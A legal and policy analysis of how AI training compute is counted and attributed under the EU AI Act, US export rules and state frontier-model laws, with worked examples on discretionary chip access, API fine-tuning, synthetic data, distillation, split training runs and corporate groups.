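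The Commission relies on recital 112 in the AI Act's preamble. According to the recital, training requires considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold. Because this planning comes before the main pre-training run, the Commission wants providers to estimate total compute before that run begins.

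This reasoning doesn't fit discretionary access very well. The owner may not have allocated anything in advance, so the developer could argue that it can't know whether the model will pass the threshold.

The argument has some force if the owner is unpredictable. But the duty requires only that the provider can foresee the result, not that it has an allocation. The Commission's formula for estimating compute uses the number of chips "used or expected to be used", and a developer can expect to use chips even if it has no right to demand them. Even a non-binding letter from the owner about next quarter's chips would make the total much easier to foresee.

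In the worked case, this could move the EU deadline for notifying the Commission from about day 23 to about day 14. If the owner usually leaves its chips in place for months, the developer can foresee on the first day that the run will last long enough to pass 10^25 FLOP. The deadline would be earlier still if the developer made its estimate before the run began.

### A run on firm and discretionary chips

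Suppose a developer has a firm contract for 20,000 H100-class chips for 90 days. The owner may also release up to 30,000 more at its discretion. The developer wants to use every chip it can get for one training run at 34% utilisation.

| Chips available | Total after 90 days | Passes 10^25 FLOP | Passes 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 firm chips only | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Day 18 | Day 173, if the run could continue that long |
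| 35,000 on average (the owner grants half of the extra compute) | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Day 10 | Day 99, if the run could continue that long |
| All 50,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Day 7 | Day 69 |

To pass 10^26 within 90 days, the developer needs about 61% of the extra compute. Whether it should expect to get that much depends on the owner's record.

If the owner has granted every past request, the developer has good reason to expect all 50,000 chips. It therefore plans, in the ordinary sense, a run above 10^26 and would have to include it in its BIS notice. If the run began on 1 January, it would pass 10^26 on 10 March. A developer that already had this plan in the autumn should have reported it in its 15 October notice, which covered activities planned until 15 April. Otherwise, it would have to report by 15 January. In California and New York, the developer would become a frontier developer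 on the day training began.

The position is less clear if the owner has refused half of the past requests. On average, the developer would get half of the extra compute and finish with 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of 10^26. But its chance of passing 10^26 depends on how many requests it makes. If it makes one request for the whole 90 days, it gets all of the extra chips or none, so the chance is 50%. If it makes nine ten-day requests, the owner must grant at least six. Assuming that each decision is independent and has even odds, the chance of that is about 25%. With a new request every day, the chance is only about 2%.

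The decisions probably wouldn't be independent, though. An owner that refuses requests whenever its own products are busy may refuse for a month and then agree for a month. Daily requests would then behave more like a few long ones, and the chance of passing 10^26 would be well above 2%. A developer therefore needs to know both how often the owner refused and why.

The developer's preparations would be better evidence of its plans than the odds. For a model with 500 billion parameters, the Commission's approximation gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP with about 17.4 trillion training tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP with about 44 trillion. A developer that has prepared 44 trillion tokens is evidently planning the larger run. The training software's settings can also indicate the planned length of the run, because developers often reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) on a schedule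 that depends on that length.

Some developers would prepare for both outcomes, with a smaller run that fits the firm chips and a larger one in case the owner agrees. The BIS draft and the state laws don't cover such alternatives. For BIS, the developer would do best to report the larger run. If the owner refused the chips, the developer would have answered some questions and would have to file seven short quarterly statements that it had nothing to report. That burden is small compared with leaving a planned frontier run unreported. The state laws impose continuing duties on frontier developers, so there is more reason to require a settled intention before applying them.

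Under the EU Act, this developer must notify the Commission whatever the owner's record, because it can foresee from the start that its firm chips alone will produce more than five times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The owner's record does affect the compute estimate in the notice, to which the 30% margin applies. If the owner has always agreed, the developer can report 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

When an owner refuses half the time, the average of 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a margin of 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, might be a poor figure to report. If the owner makes one decision for the whole 90 days, the true total will be either 5.2 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^26, both outside that margin. The developer would do better to report one of these totals and explain what it has assumed about the owner.

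| Test on day 0 | Owner has granted every request | Owner has refused half |
|---|---|---|
| BIS draft, training run | Report the run in the next notice | Report it if the developer has prepared a run above 10^26; unclear if it has prepared for both outcomes |
| BIS draft, cluster | No report, since even 50,000 chips are below the threshold | No report, for the same reason |
| California and New York | Frontier developer once training starts | Frontier developer once training starts if it is seriously aiming above 10^26 |
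| EU AI Act | Notify within two weeks, with an estimate of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Notify within two weeks, with an estimate that depends on how the owner makes its decisions |
| British rule on conditional rights, adapted to chips | 20,000 chips count | 20,000 chips count |

The entries for the BIS draft and the state laws are inferences from their wording. The last row is the same in both columns because on day 0 the owner hasn't yet released any of the extra chips.

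The owner's record of granting requests would matter under the EU Act if the developer were a tenth of the size. With 2,000 firm chips and 3,000 discretionary ones, it would reach 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP on the firm chips and 1.3 × 10^25 on all of them. If the owner had never refused a request, the developer would have to notify the Commission because of chips it couldn't demand. If the owner had refused half of the developer's requests, the average total would be 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But a developer that had made a single request would still have an even chance of exceeding the threshold, and that seems enough to be "reasonably likely".

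A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. Suppose the smaller developer makes nine ten-day requests and the owner grants the first four. The developer then needs two of the remaining five to reach the threshold. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of that is 81%, so it should notify the Commission without waiting to cross the threshold. Early notice places little burden on the developer, because the duties for models with systemic risk apply only once the model meets the legal conditions. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

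Monitoring has to continue after the main run because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The American states also count a model's total compute. Suppose the larger developer gets half of the extra compute, finishes its run at 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the model. If the owner then lends the developer the 30,000 discretionary chips for ten days of fine-tuning, the model's total will pass 10^26 FLOP on the tenth day.

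## Training and data generation through an API

Unlike a developer that fine-tunes a model on borrowed chips, a customer that sends data or prompts through an API usually can't count the chips involved, so it may not be able to measure how much compute it uses. Its access is also at the discretion of the compute provider, which can withdraw the product.

### Three services and who decides what

Tinker is a managed training service from the American AI company Thinking Machines. According to the company's *Tinker*, the customer writes a short program containing the data, the training loop (the steps that training repeats) and the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors). The program runs on a computer without AI chips. Thinking Machines spreads the work over its chips, handles hardware failures and promises to carry out "the exact computation you specified".

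Tinker works with open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with 1 billion to more than a trillion parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The customer can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere.

Google's fine-tuning API for its Gemini models leaves the customer less to decide. The customer supplies examples and picks a base model and a region, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. The customer can also set the number of passes through the data and the size of the adapter, the small added part that the service trains. But Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* recommends leaving these settings and the learning rate to automatic selection. Its sample program checks once a minute whether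 the job has ended, then prints the name of the tuned model. Google deploys that model in its own cloud.

With OpenAI's inference API, the customer chooses the model and the prompts, and OpenAI controls the rest, including how long the model stays available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before OpenAI shuts down a generally available model, but previews may get only two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any notice period. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several GPT-5 and o3 versions on 11 December. A developer using one of them to generate training data had six months to finish or change models.

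OpenAI is also withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

Training on another model's output also requires its owner's permission. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher or parent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation notes that AI companies authorise this in some cases, for instance to adapt a model to the life sciences. It warns that malicious actors can use unauthorised distillation to copy a model's main abilities without its safety measures.

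| | Managed training (Tinker) | Fine-tuning API (Gemini) | Inference API (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer decides | Base model, data, loss function, training loop | Base model, data, a few optional settings | Model, prompts, what to do with the output |
| Compute provider decides | Which chips to use and how to divide the work | The same, plus the training method | Everything about the model and the hardware |
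| Customer can keep | The trained weights | Access to a tuned model in Google's cloud | The output |
| Customer knows | Tokens and, for most open models, parameters | Tokens, but not parameters | Tokens, but not parameters |

The last row matters most for counting, because a customer needs both numbers to estimate its operations without a chip count.

### Modifying another company's model

In the EU, a customer that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of the modified model and take on a provider's legal duties. The European Commission thinks this should happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, or more than 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

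The mark rises with the size of the original model because processing the same data takes more operations on a larger model. Fully retraining a model on new data therefore reaches the mark when the new tokens, counting repeats, number a third of the original ones. LoRA needs more data because it keeps the original parameters fixed. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, counts about four operations per token for each fixed parameter and six for each parameter that changes. On that count, a Tinker customer would reach the mark only after training on about half as many tokens as the original developer did. The European Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

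Some modifiers can't find out the original figure or estimate it. They must then use a fixed mark, which depends on the kind of model they started from:

- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a model with systemic risk;
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it is any other general-purpose model.

The fixed marks are strict. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example is well below the true mark of 10^25 but above the fixed one of 3.3 × 10^24. It would become a provider only because nobody had told it the original figure. The company therefore has a reason to ask for that figure, though the original developer has no particular reason to disclose it.

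The fixed mark replaces only the original model's figure, so the modifier still has to estimate its own compute. A Gemini customer doesn't know the model's size, but it can usually rule out reaching the mark. If the model had a trillion parameters, adapter training would take about 830 billion tokens to reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than the few million tokens of customer-service transcripts a company might upload.

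A customer that fine-tunes a model through an API may not count as its modifier. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who does. Google keeps the tuned model in its cloud, which points toward Google as the modifier, while a Tinker customer can download the weights. Control over the weights is a better guide here than it was for attributing a cluster, because several of the EU duties involve testing a model and protecting it from theft, and whoever holds the weights is best placed to do both.

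A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

The one-third rule can leave a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a clear provider. When a developer builds on existing weights, the guidelines count the earlier training toward the new model's cumulative total. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the modification used only 22% of the original compute, so the company would normally not be a provider. The original developer had no part in the change. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, since the one-third mark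 is only indicative and passing the systemic-risk threshold looks like a significant change.

### Synthetic data and distillation in the EU

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. Producing and using it takes compute at three stages: training the model that generates the data, running that model, and training the new model on the result. The third stage is ordinary training compute, so the dispute concerns the first two.

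The European Commission counts the second part for private data because recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in a model's cumulative compute. Samples that a developer discards also count. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations for all 100, since it couldn't have picked the best ten without them. A data generation experiment that fails completely doesn't count if the developer discards its results.

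These rules apply when a company is assessing whether a model poses systemic risk, or when the model already does. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the parameters. A company modifying a small model therefore needn't include the compute used to generate its data when it checks whether it has reached the one-third mark.

Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A developer could use this exemption by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it, but its competitors could then use the data too, which is a large disadvantage to accept to avoid a notice.

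The compute used to train a parent model never counts toward a distilled student's total. For example, a developer might take a parent that required 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private data with it, and then train a student with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, even though the parent's training compute was fifty times that threshold.

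*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists distillation and fine-tuning among the gaps in rules based on training compute. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the AI Act was drafted, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and other later stages, which can use a lot of compute and often go uncounted.

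Adding the parent's compute to the student's would overcount. Every student of a frontier model would exceed the threshold, including a tiny one that runs on a phone, and the same parent's compute could count toward thousands of students. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably say how much of a parent's training compute turns into better data for the student. The European Commission can still designate a dangerous student model as posing systemic risk, even if its compute is below the threshold.

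### Whether bought operations count

The Commission's rule depends on whether the data is public, and makes no exception for data that another company generated. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting the compute a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships. It would exempt free and open resources, allow estimates where a closed service doesn't disclose its figures, and add a separate cost threshold.

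The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, takes a narrower view in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The brief excludes compute used to train versions of a model that the developer discards, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. If a developer combines several models and trains the combination further, the compute for all of them counts toward the total. Models that only work side by side and have never been trained together are counted separately.

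The brief doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. By its logic, though, a model behind an API that has never trained jointly with the customer's model would have a separate compute total, and the customer wouldn't count the operations that generated its data. Rejected samples resemble discarded versions, so a developer would probably leave them out even if it generated them itself. This method would give the forum's members less to report, but it would also be practical, because developers would need only figures they already have.

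Erben and colleagues reach a similar result for a different reason. They would count data generation only when the data depends on the current state of the model in training. They consider data that other developers could reuse to be more like a dataset of human writing, which nobody counts. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports the opposite view.

Erben and colleagues' example shows why some data generation has to count. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Leaving out the generation would miss more than 99% of the compute. They count the generation compute because the moves depended on the program's skill at that moment. Generating a large dataset through an inference API can also take a great deal of compute, but under their test that compute doesn't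 count if someone else could train on the dataset too.

A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for direct training on data that includes a private synthetic dataset, which took another company 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate. Training and data generation together total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Method | Do the bought operations count? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, because the data is private | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
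| Casper, Bailey and Schreier | Yes, because the developer bought them | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Frontier Model Forum | Probably not | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Erben and colleagues | No, if other developers could reuse the data | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |

Under the EU Act, the developer is far above the threshold of 10^25 operations whether or not it counts the compute used to generate the data. Whether it counts that compute matters at a threshold of 10^26, and the American texts don't clearly settle the question. The BIS draft requires a model to be learning during a training run, and a finished model that generates text for a customer is not learning. The definitions in California and New York don't mention synthetic data. A developer in either state could argue that it used only 8 × 10^25 operations to train its model and that the seller used the rest to make a product.

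That argument is plausible on the wording, but a legislator should be reluctant to accept it. If the developer had generated the same data on its own chips, the model would be just as capable. Erben and colleagues warn against treating in-house data differently from data a company acquires elsewhere, and they avoid the difference by excluding both. Including both also avoids it, and better serves a threshold meant to identify the most capable models. Excluding both would let a developer move compute out of its total by training on less raw text and using more compute to generate better examples.

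Double counting is unlikely. The seller ran a finished model, so the 3 × 10^25 operations don't count toward that model's training total.

### How the customer could know

A developer that generates data through an inference API knows how many tokens it received, including those it later threw away. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. The estimate is therefore:

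operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

If the model has 500 billion active parameters, 3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 30 trillion tokens. But the developer doesn't know the number of parameters. The same tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP with 100 billion active parameters, for a total of 8.6 × 10^25, and 6 × 10^25 FLOP with a trillion, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. The developer passes 10^26 if the model has more than about 333 billion active parameters, and an outsider could easily guess wrong about whether it does.

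A developer that buys a finished dataset knows even less about the compute used to make it. If it receives 3 trillion tokens, the seller may have generated exactly that many, or generated ten times as many and kept the best tenth. Some datasets also come from several models. UltraFeedback, a published collection of rated answers, drew on 17, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute.

The EU's error margin would cover most of this uncertainty. Thirty per cent of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is 3.3 × 10^25, more than the whole bought amount. If the developer knows its direct training compute exactly, the true bought figure could be anything from zero to 6.3 × 10^25 without taking the estimate outside the margin. But a developer a tenth of this size, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of direct training and about 3 × 10^24 of bought data, still wouldn't know whether it had passed the EU threshold.

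The invoice also helps indicate how much compute the seller used, which may be why a separate cost threshold appeals to Casper and his co-authors. Erben and colleagues cite a rough training cost of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, so 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million. A seller that charged much less than that probably used fewer operations, unless it sold at a loss or had unusually cheap chips. A higher price proves little, because it may include a large profit. Erben and colleagues also estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year, so the conversion goes out of date.

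### Whether the API operator should supply the figure

The operator is the only party that knows the size of its model, and it already counts its customers' tokens to bill them, so it could easily multiply the two to estimate the compute each customer used. But it doesn't know how many of those tokens became training data, since a customer might use most of them to answer its own users' questions. The operator could therefore supply the operations per token or the total for an account, and the customer would have to supply the share it trained on.

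The main objection is that the figure would reveal a trade secret. A customer told that its 30 trillion tokens took 3 × 10^25 FLOP could use the compute per token to work out that the model has about 500 billion active parameters. Rounding would hide some of this, but it could also hide whether the customer had passed the threshold. A better option is for the operator to send the exact figure to the regulator, which could combine it with the customer's own report and tell the customer only whether it was over the threshold.

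Such a duty should cover only large purchases, for instance those above 10^24 FLOP, which is 1% of a 10^26 threshold. A customer using a model with 500 billion active parameters would have to generate a trillion tokens to reach that cut-off, so nearly all API users would be exempt. The duty would also have to apply to dataset sellers and include the compute used for samples they rejected. Otherwise, developers could avoid the count by buying the data ready-made.

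Some operators will be abroad or will refuse. The rule could then follow the structure of the EU's fixed marks and let the developer assume a prescribed model size. If the prescribed size were a trillion active parameters, the developer in the example would have to add 6 × 10^25 FLOP and report. A high assumption would sometimes make a developer report a model that was below the threshold, which is tolerable if reporting is the only consequence. It would also give large customers a reason to demand the true figure before signing a contract.

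None of this would reach a customer that trains on an API's output without permission. Such a customer has a strong incentive to hide what the output is for, and an operator that found out would be more likely to close the account than to send the customer a compute figure.

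## Several compute providers, several customers, and who reports

An API operator sees only part of the compute behind a customer's model, and so does any company that supplies only some of the chips. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, split equally among three compute providers, so that each supplies 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If each provider has to report only customers that use more than 10^26 FLOP of its compute, none of the three will report the run, even though it is 20% over the threshold.

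The opposite error can occur when customers report capacity. Five developers might have discretionary access to the same cluster, which has a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The owner could release the whole cluster to any of them, so each reports all of it. A regulator that adds up the reports gets 10^21 FLOP/s, five times the actual capacity.

### A run split among three compute providers

Splitting the run doesn't reduce what the developer has to count under the EU and state thresholds. It probably wouldn't under the BIS draft either, since moving a job to another data centre is unlikely to start a new run. But only the developer knows the total. To check that figure, or to find a developer that hasn't reported, a government needs records from companies that may not know about each other.

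A developer can split a training run fairly easily by using the compute providers in turn. With 40,000 H100-class chips at 34% utilisation, it would spend about 34 days at each one and then copy the partly trained model to the next. Using all three at once is harder, because the links between sites are usually slower than the network inside a data centre. A developer with discretionary access may also have an innocent reason to split a run, since it has to finish somewhere else if one owner takes its chips back.

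*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what compute providers could tell a regulator about their customers. It concludes that providers can estimate how many operations a large job uses and can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, mostly with data they already collect.

| Type of data | Examples | Do compute providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
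|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Compute providers usually can't inspect it |

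Billing data is the hardest to falsify, but it gives only an upper limit on the operations. In the split run, each compute provider rented out 40,000 chips for 34.4 days. Those chips would have performed 1.18 × 10^26 operations at their theoretical peak, so each provider's bills are consistent with a run above 10^26, but only at 85% utilisation, which is implausible for a large training run. Data on how busy the chips were would lower the estimate to about 4 × 10^25.

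Neither kind of data shows which model the operations were used for. A customer that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at a single compute provider may have trained one model above the threshold or three well below it. The provider also can't tell whether a job continues a training run started in another company's data centre. A job that generates private synthetic data may look like ordinary inference, although the European Commission counts that compute toward the model's total.

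Heim and colleagues think nobody can currently verify such details without looking at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing runs a job in a protected part of the hardware that even the compute provider can't inspect. With further development, it might let a customer prove particular facts about the job without revealing the rest.

American constitutional law may also limit what a government can demand. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the government can probably make compute providers disclose objective figures such as processing power and training time. Lu sees more serious problems with access to encrypted data. Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own encryption keys, so those customers may reasonably expect privacy, and forcing the companies to hand over the data could be an unconstitutional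 search. Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption software would compel it to speak, since code can be a form of expression.

On this view, a government could require compute providers to report chip-hours and utilisation, which is most of what it needs to estimate compute. It would have more trouble requiring them to find out whether two jobs trained the same model. The developer already knows that, so the government could require the developer to give each large run a reference number and pass it to every compute provider it uses. The providers would report the number along with the chips and dates, and the regulator would add up the compute for each run.

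A dishonest developer could use a different number at each site, so compute providers should also name their large customers, at a lower threshold than the one for developers. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, all three providers in the example would report the developer. To avoid being named, the developer would need at least a dozen providers, which would be difficult because few companies can lend out tens of thousands of chips.

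The developer could still rent through three subsidiaries with unrelated names. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the closer checks banks make on risky customers, which can include finding out who ultimately owns or controls a company. Such checks are expensive, but very few customers buy enough compute to need them.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed giving American cloud companies part of this work. Its draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), concerned only foreign customers. A cloud company would have had to report any transaction it knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. According to Lu, the report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses.

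The draft also covered foreign resellers, which rent American cloud capacity and sell it on. BIS was concerned that hackers could hide behind resellers that didn't check their customers' identities. The order that the draft implemented required cloud companies to stop supplying any foreign reseller that didn't report its customers' large training runs. These reports would have helped the government find a developer that bought compute through several resellers.

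It would have done less about a run split among cloud companies. Lu notes that the draft defined a training run as a person's transaction with a compute provider to train a model. Under that definition, the run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would count as three training runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each.

Cloud companies and their trade associations replied that they lacked the information to comply, because they don't monitor what customers do on rented machines. The findings of Heim and colleagues suggest that this is only partly right, because a cloud company can estimate how many operations a customer used but can't tell from power consumption and network traffic whether the resulting model can help a hacker. The draft depended on both the model's size and its capabilities, and Lu criticises it for not explaining who would assess the capabilities or how.

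A duty based only on chip-hours would have been easier to meet. A cloud company that must report only what it knows also has some reason not to investigate, and a chip-hours duty would have removed that reason.

The part of the proposal about training runs relied on Executive Order 14110 and appears to have lapsed with it. The identity checks rely on an earlier order that Trump signed in January 2021, so BIS could still adopt them. The Cloud Security Act, a milder alternative that two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports might expose some offenders, but they wouldn't give a regulator a reliable count of anyone's compute.

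### Remote access in export law

The government wanted reports on foreign customers partly because export law didn't cover most of them. American export rules traditionally apply to things that move, such as chips, software and technical information. A company needed a licence to ship an advanced chip to China, but it could usually install the same chip in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer.

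BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The customer was buying a service, much as a customer without a lease does under the accounting rules.

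There were exceptions even before the rules changed in late 2026. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some chip exports to China only if the recipient screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

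U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS general authority over remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition doesn't mention any right to the item, so discretionary access would qualify.

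The Senate had not passed the bill by November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

BIS went ahead without the bill and issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

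A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though the chips don't move. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of this, because BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming it needed new powers.

"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100-class chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 34% utilisation, they would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. The export threshold therefore covers far smaller customers than the reporting thresholds.

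The rule covers some kinds of splitting. BIS adds up the access that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system. Three compute providers that trained a model together might count as linked, but three that took turns probably wouldn't. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing power supplied through an intermediary. It also applies when another company trains a model and supplies it to a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

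It is less clear how the rule treats chips that an owner may release but hasn't. WilmerHale describes the threshold in terms of the access companies receive, while Jones Day writes of "accessible computing power". If a Chinese developer had 700 chips and the owner could release 1,400 more at its discretion, the developer would be below the threshold under WilmerHale's description but well above it under Jones Day's.

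BIS also claims that an older rule already covered some remote users. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this includes chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such an entity, meaning that it uses more than half of the compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules the claim as a retroactive ban, because many companies had understood such rentals to be lawful.

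However that dispute ends, the 50% test is a rare example of attributing chips to a customer based on how much it uses them. In the worked case, it would not attribute the cluster to the developer, which uses only a fifth of the chips. It would attribute the cluster to a sole customer that used all 200,000, even if the owner could refuse access at any time. If five customers each used a fifth, it would attribute the cluster to none of them, so a reporting rule with only this test would not cover any of them, even one that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

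### Five customers of one cluster

Each of the five developers that reported 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s could be right about how much compute the owner might release to it. But the regulator is wrong to add the figures together, because the owner can't give the whole cluster to all five at once. If the owner also reports the cluster, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Listing all five developers could still be right if the government wants to know who could train a frontier model. The owner could lend the whole cluster to each developer in turn for about 17 days, so all five could pass the training threshold within 86 days. If the government instead wants to know how much computing power the country has, it must count the cluster once.

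It could do both if the owner gave the cluster an identifying number and every customer included that number in its report. The regulator would then count each cluster only once. Customers should also state separately how many chips they have now and how many more the owner might release. If each of the five customers had 40,000 chips, the figures for current chips would add up to the cluster's true speed.

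The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already counts some assets twice deliberately. It limits how much radio spectrum mobile phone companies can accumulate, and it looks more closely at deals that would give one company more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in a local market. Under section 20.22 of the FCC's rules, spectrum that a licence holder leases to another company counts toward both companies' holdings if the lease permits commercial use and runs for more than a year. A series of shorter terms that together exceed a year also qualifies.

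Suppose one company has licences for 150 MHz of spectrum and leases 30 MHz of it for five years to a competitor that has licences for another 100 MHz. The FCC counts the leased 30 MHz for both companies, so it attributes 150 MHz to the first and 130 MHz to the second. These add up to 280 MHz, although the companies have only 250 MHz between them. The double counting does no harm, because the FCC compares each company's holdings with the amount of suitable spectrum in the market, which it knows without adding up the companies' figures.

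A cluster threshold could use the FCC's method, since it also tests one company at a time. In the worked case, this would count 200,000 chips for the owner and 40,000 for the developer, the same as under the adapted securities rule. The FCC counts a long-term lease for the lessee even if the licence holder keeps day-to-day control of the spectrum. Regulators applying this method to compute therefore wouldn't have to decide which company controls the chips, as they would under FERC's method.

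However, the FCC's one-year minimum would suit compute no better than the accounting exemption for short leases. A phone company may need years to build a network and win customers with leased spectrum, but under a one-year minimum, none of the developer's 40,000 chips would count toward its total.

### Parents, affiliates and partners

Companies in one corporate group often share chips without a formal contract. California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. The law's $500 million test combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, but the definition doesn't combine their compute.

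Suppose the developer in the worked case is a laboratory with no revenue, and it uses chips that its parent company owns and lends at its discretion. The parent has annual revenue of $5 billion. The laboratory becomes a frontier developer because of its own training run, and the parent's revenue subjects the laboratory to the heavier duties. The parent doesn't become a frontier developer merely by owning the chips, though it might if it ordered the training.

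A group could also divide the training between two subsidiaries. If one trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the other fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary has used that much. California's definition of a frontier model includes the original training and later modifications, so the second subsidiary would probably have to count both. Adding up the compute that affiliates use on the same model would be clearer. Compute they use on different models should be counted separately, or a group with a dozen small models might appear to have one very large one.

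A group's total matters even more for a cluster threshold. A parent could divide its 200,000 chips among three subsidiaries, each with a peak of about 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If each subsidiary possessed only its own chips, none would reach the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. Counting the group as one entity would prevent this, and the parent could file a single report for the whole cluster.

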